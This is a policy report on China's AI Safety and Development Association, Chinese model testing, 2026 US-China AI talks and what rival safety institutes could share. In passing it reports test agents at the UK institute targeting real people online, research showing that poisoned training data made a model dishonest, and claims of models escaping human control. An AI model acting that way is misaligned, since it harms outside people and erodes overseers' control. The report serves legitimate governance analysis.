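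## China's counterpart and what rival institutes can share

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, deals with foreign institutes and governments and leaves the testing of AI models to its member organisations. Its founders launched it at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, three months after the Network held its first meeting, which did not include China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described it as a way for China to take part in international discussions on AI.

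### A coalition based at Tsinghua

The most detailed account of the association is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), a Carnegie Endowment study that draws on dozens of interviews. It describes a network of existing organisations rather than a new agency. There are eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
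- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- three AI research centres: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two research bodies under the industry ministry: the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)

CCID is the surprising member because it works mainly on industrial development and has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle the association's administration or represent industry among the many safety researchers.

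The association's best-known scientist is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In 2024 he told a conference in Shanghai that if people did nothing about much more powerful AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has briefed the UN Security Council on AI and directs a separate AI safety institute for the city of Beijing. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, announced the association in Paris and in a newspaper article, but its website does not list her.

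The association's legal standing is unclear. Fu wrote that the government had supported its creation, and Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not tell which ministry was responsible. Four months later, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that an official from China's economic planning commission had confirmed the government's backing. The association still had no staff or budget of its own. It used Tsinghua's address and phone number, and its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

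This loose structure spared the government from choosing a winner. In 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become China's institute, and some already claimed the title on their websites.

Since its launch, CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It also reissued, under its own name, safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made through an industry alliance. DeepSeek, which had signed the original version, was missing from the new one.

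At the same conference a year later, it held a private evening discussion on evaluation and standards for more than 70 people, including members of British, American, South Korean and Singaporean delegations. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) says that CnAISDA, "representing China", will work with foreign institutes and do research on evaluation. But the test methods Yao presented that evening came from his team at Tsinghua.

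### Who tests models in China

CAICT has published safety tests since 2024. In July 2025 it rated 15 open-weight coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and two from DeepSeek. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

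A Chinese government body had no obvious political reason to rate 11 of 15 Chinese models as medium or high risk, so these findings are fairly believable. CAICT seems more cautious about naming the models it criticises. In a report that November, it said attacks had tripled one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful answers, but did not name the model. Ding found that most of the report's results were anonymous, although CAICT released full results for the coding models, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Companies volunteer for these tests and receive certificates they can show to customers, so CAICT, like the UK institute, depends on the goodwill of the developers it tests.

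According to CAICT's report, foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious use, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values. In a joint test with the company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 touched on "sensitive categories". A Chinese tester may mark DeepSeek's models down for departing from the Communist Party narratives that the US centre marked them down for repeating.

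The Shanghai AI Laboratory's work is closer to the UK institute's. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, selected eight Chinese and five American models and studied five risks: cyber attacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The cyber tests included a public set of security puzzles and 32 simulated environments. The models quickly solved easy and moderate puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and rarely recovered from a mistake. All of these models were available by January 2026, and by July the leading American models were much better at long attacks. In a separate experiment on deception, making 1 to 5% of a model's training data misleading was enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects.

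Other Chinese organisations do similar work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of frontier-risk tests that Zeng's Beijing institute helped develop. Concordia AI, which is not a founding member of CnAISDA, runs a platform that tracks the risks of leading models. In August 2026, Concordia AI announced in *AI Safety in China* that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

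CnAISDA's members could therefore give it a serious testing programme, although Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear. The government may also know less about its developers' unreleased models than foreigners assume. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor whose interview Ding summarises, says that Chinese rules do not require developers to regularly attack their own frontier models to find weaknesses, and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government.

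### Representing China or advising it

One reading of CnAISDA, held by Singer and colleagues, is that its main job is to represent China abroad, and that the Party supports it largely to gain a part in global discussions. It lets China meet other safety institutes without imposing new requirements on Chinese developers. Its English website, launch in Paris, lack of staff and guest list in Shanghai in 2026 all fit this reading.

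China has since created a larger organization for AI diplomacy. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding countries, including Russia, Brazil and Pakistan, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). CnAISDA's remaining advantage is that it can approach foreign testers as a fellow safety institute.

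The other reading is that CnAISDA gives worried scientists more influence at home. Several were warning about catastrophic risks before China had a diplomatic reason to raise them, and international recognition may have made officials more willing to listen. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026) reported that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks in September 2026.

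Two months later *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

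Chinese officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership considers important, so the essay is better evidence of concern at home than an English speech in Paris would be. But the essay is about global governance, so it may also be meant to support China's diplomacy. It is weak evidence of CnAISDA's influence, because Party leaders have many other advisers on AI, including the security services.

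This alarm may not be the dominant view. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that most Chinese policymakers regard AI as powerful but governable. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found regulators still preoccupied with controlling content.

The founders' domestic influence is easier to see in their other jobs. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs a national standards group on AI safety, with vice-chairs from CAICT and a police research institute. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results (AI Safety in China). Singer and colleagues expected the association to matter mainly through the influence its members gained. On this evidence, the first reading is accurate for the association, although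 the second applies to its members.

CnAISDA does no testing, so its diplomatic work cannot distort test results, but it also has no findings of its own to offer a foreign institute. A tester in London or Washington who wants Chinese results needs to speak to the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT. American testers would have to be careful with BAAI, because the US government restricts exports to it. Singapore has already worked with BAAI on finding weaknesses in AI models.

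### Official talks in 2026

The American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in May 2024, then held no more for two years. Unofficial contact continued, and CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) counts 14 rounds of talks since 2019 between the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Tsinghua security centre that Fu Ying leads. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to restart official talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the plan one of the visit's three most important achievements, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

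Talks in July exposed a dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

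The accusation did not stop the talks. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of trade consultations in the United States, evidently not counting the July talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

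On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

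Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules for AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

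The public statements on these talks name finance and trade officials, not the US centre or CnAISDA. These officials have the authority to make a deal, but they also negotiate over tariffs and chips, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt an exchange of safety information. The distillation dispute also makes the talks harder to defend in Washington, because critics can ask why the government would share testing methods with a country it accuses of copying American models.

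Some Americans do not expect Beijing to negotiate on AI safety in good faith. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Doubts about Beijing's good faith matter less for information that the recipient can check independently.

### What rivals could exchange

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) assesses whether cooperation in four areas of technical safety work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. It suggests that shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI may be suitable for cooperation. It raises more concern about tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, which can involve national security information. The table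 applies similar questions to five things institutes could exchange, and adds whether the recipient could check them.

| What they share | Main benefit | What it reveals | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Helps tell an accident from an attack | Security failures, and perhaps what an unreleased model can do | Partly, from its own records |
| Test methods | Makes results comparable | Little, unless they also help developers improve models | Yes, by trying them |
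| Results on open-weight models | Gives early warning and saves work | What the sender can test for | Yes, by repeating the tests |
| Safeguards | Makes models harder to misuse anywhere | How to get round them | Partly, on released models |
| Dangerous-capability findings | Warns of a threat before release | Who is ahead, and possibly how to cause harm | Hardly at all for closed models |

The first two items are the ones on Bessent's agenda. One would expect rivals to start with these, since neither requires a government to disclose how good its best models are.

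**Incident reports.** The UK institute had an accident in July 2026, when AI agents in a test targeted real people on the internet. If the agents had been running in a Chinese laboratory and targeting Americans, investigators would have seen a cyber attack coming from China. A quick alert could have prevented retaliation.

But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so the alert needs details that the victim can check against its own records, such as times, accounts and internet addresses. Both sides have an incentive to report only what the other will notice anyway. If a model evaded its developers' control without touching any outside computer, the rival would learn a lot from a report but probably wouldn't notice if none was sent. Agreeing on a threshold for reporting in advance would leave officials less room to exclude an embarrassing incident, but it wouldn't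 help if developers had failed to tell their government about the incident.

**Test methods.** Much of this exchange already happens through publication. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's first risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), cites the UK institute's testing software, Inspect. Anyone can read the Network's guidance. Official talks could add what testers seldom publish, such as which methods they tried and abandoned. The main danger, as with admitting China to the Network, is sharing techniques that could also help developers improve their models.

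The risk of distillation could also limit what institutes share. The American, British and Singaporean institutes found out why their maths scores differed by reading each other's transcripts. But transcripts of a leading closed model solving hard tasks are what a company needs for distillation, so American officials are unlikely to give China many of them. Testers could avoid this by comparing methods on an open-weight model, whose answers anyone can generate.

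Results on open-weight models are the easiest findings to check, and a recipient does not have to rerun them all. Suppose one institute sends another 100 results and the recipient reruns ten at random. If 20 of the results are false, the recipient has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only five are false, the chance falls to about 42%. Spot checks therefore catch widespread falsification much better than a few well-chosen false results. The two institutes would also need to use the same instructions and software, because differences in setup could otherwise look like cheating.

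As a good first project, an American and a Chinese institute could test the same model separately and exchange results simultaneously, so that neither could adjust its findings to the other's. Agreement between them would be hard to dismiss as propaganda. They might disagree over which model to test, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Beijing could reasonably ask to include some American ones, such as Google's Gemma, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already tested.

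Each country has a direct interest in the other's safeguards, because criminals anywhere can download a Chinese model or buy access to an American one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November, came from contributors at Concordia AI and Z.ai. In July, the US centre had criticised Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for never refusing certain requests to develop exploits.

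Public criticism is already a one-way form of sharing. After the US centre's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Concordia AI's newsletter noted that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages and that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. The developers may have made these changes for other reasons, including pressure from Chinese regulators. Washington has given Beijing much less information about how American safeguards fail.

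A working jailbreak is useful to attackers until the developer fixes it, so it would be safer for institutes to tell the developer first and the rival government later. How much testers can check also depends on the model. They can examine the safeguards built into a downloaded model, although other users can remove those safeguards. They can try the public version of a closed model but cannot see how the company monitors its users.

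**Dangerous-capability findings.** A warning that an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen would give other countries time to prepare, but they would also learn how advanced the model was. Soviet and American seismologists could exchange bomb yields without revealing how the bombs worked, whereas a high score on a difficult biology test is itself information a rival wants. The details could also help people who want to cause harm.

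Institutes could limit what they share to warnings that a model has crossed an agreed threshold. CnAISDA's founding document proposed "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic risks, so China could hardly object to the idea in principle. But a foreign government could not check such a warning about a closed model. It might suspect the sender of exaggerating the danger to make a rival slow down, or of withholding warnings about its own models to avoid restrictions.

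Graylin and colleagues think the two countries have a better chance of cooperating against cyber, biological and chemical misuse than on keeping AI under human control. Both governments fear criminals and terrorists, but the details of misuse tests are also the most sensitive. The institutes could share the remedy and withhold most of the finding. If a model finds a flaw in software that both countries use, for instance, one institute can send the other a fix. The recipient can check that the fix works without learning which model found the flaw or how good it is at finding others.
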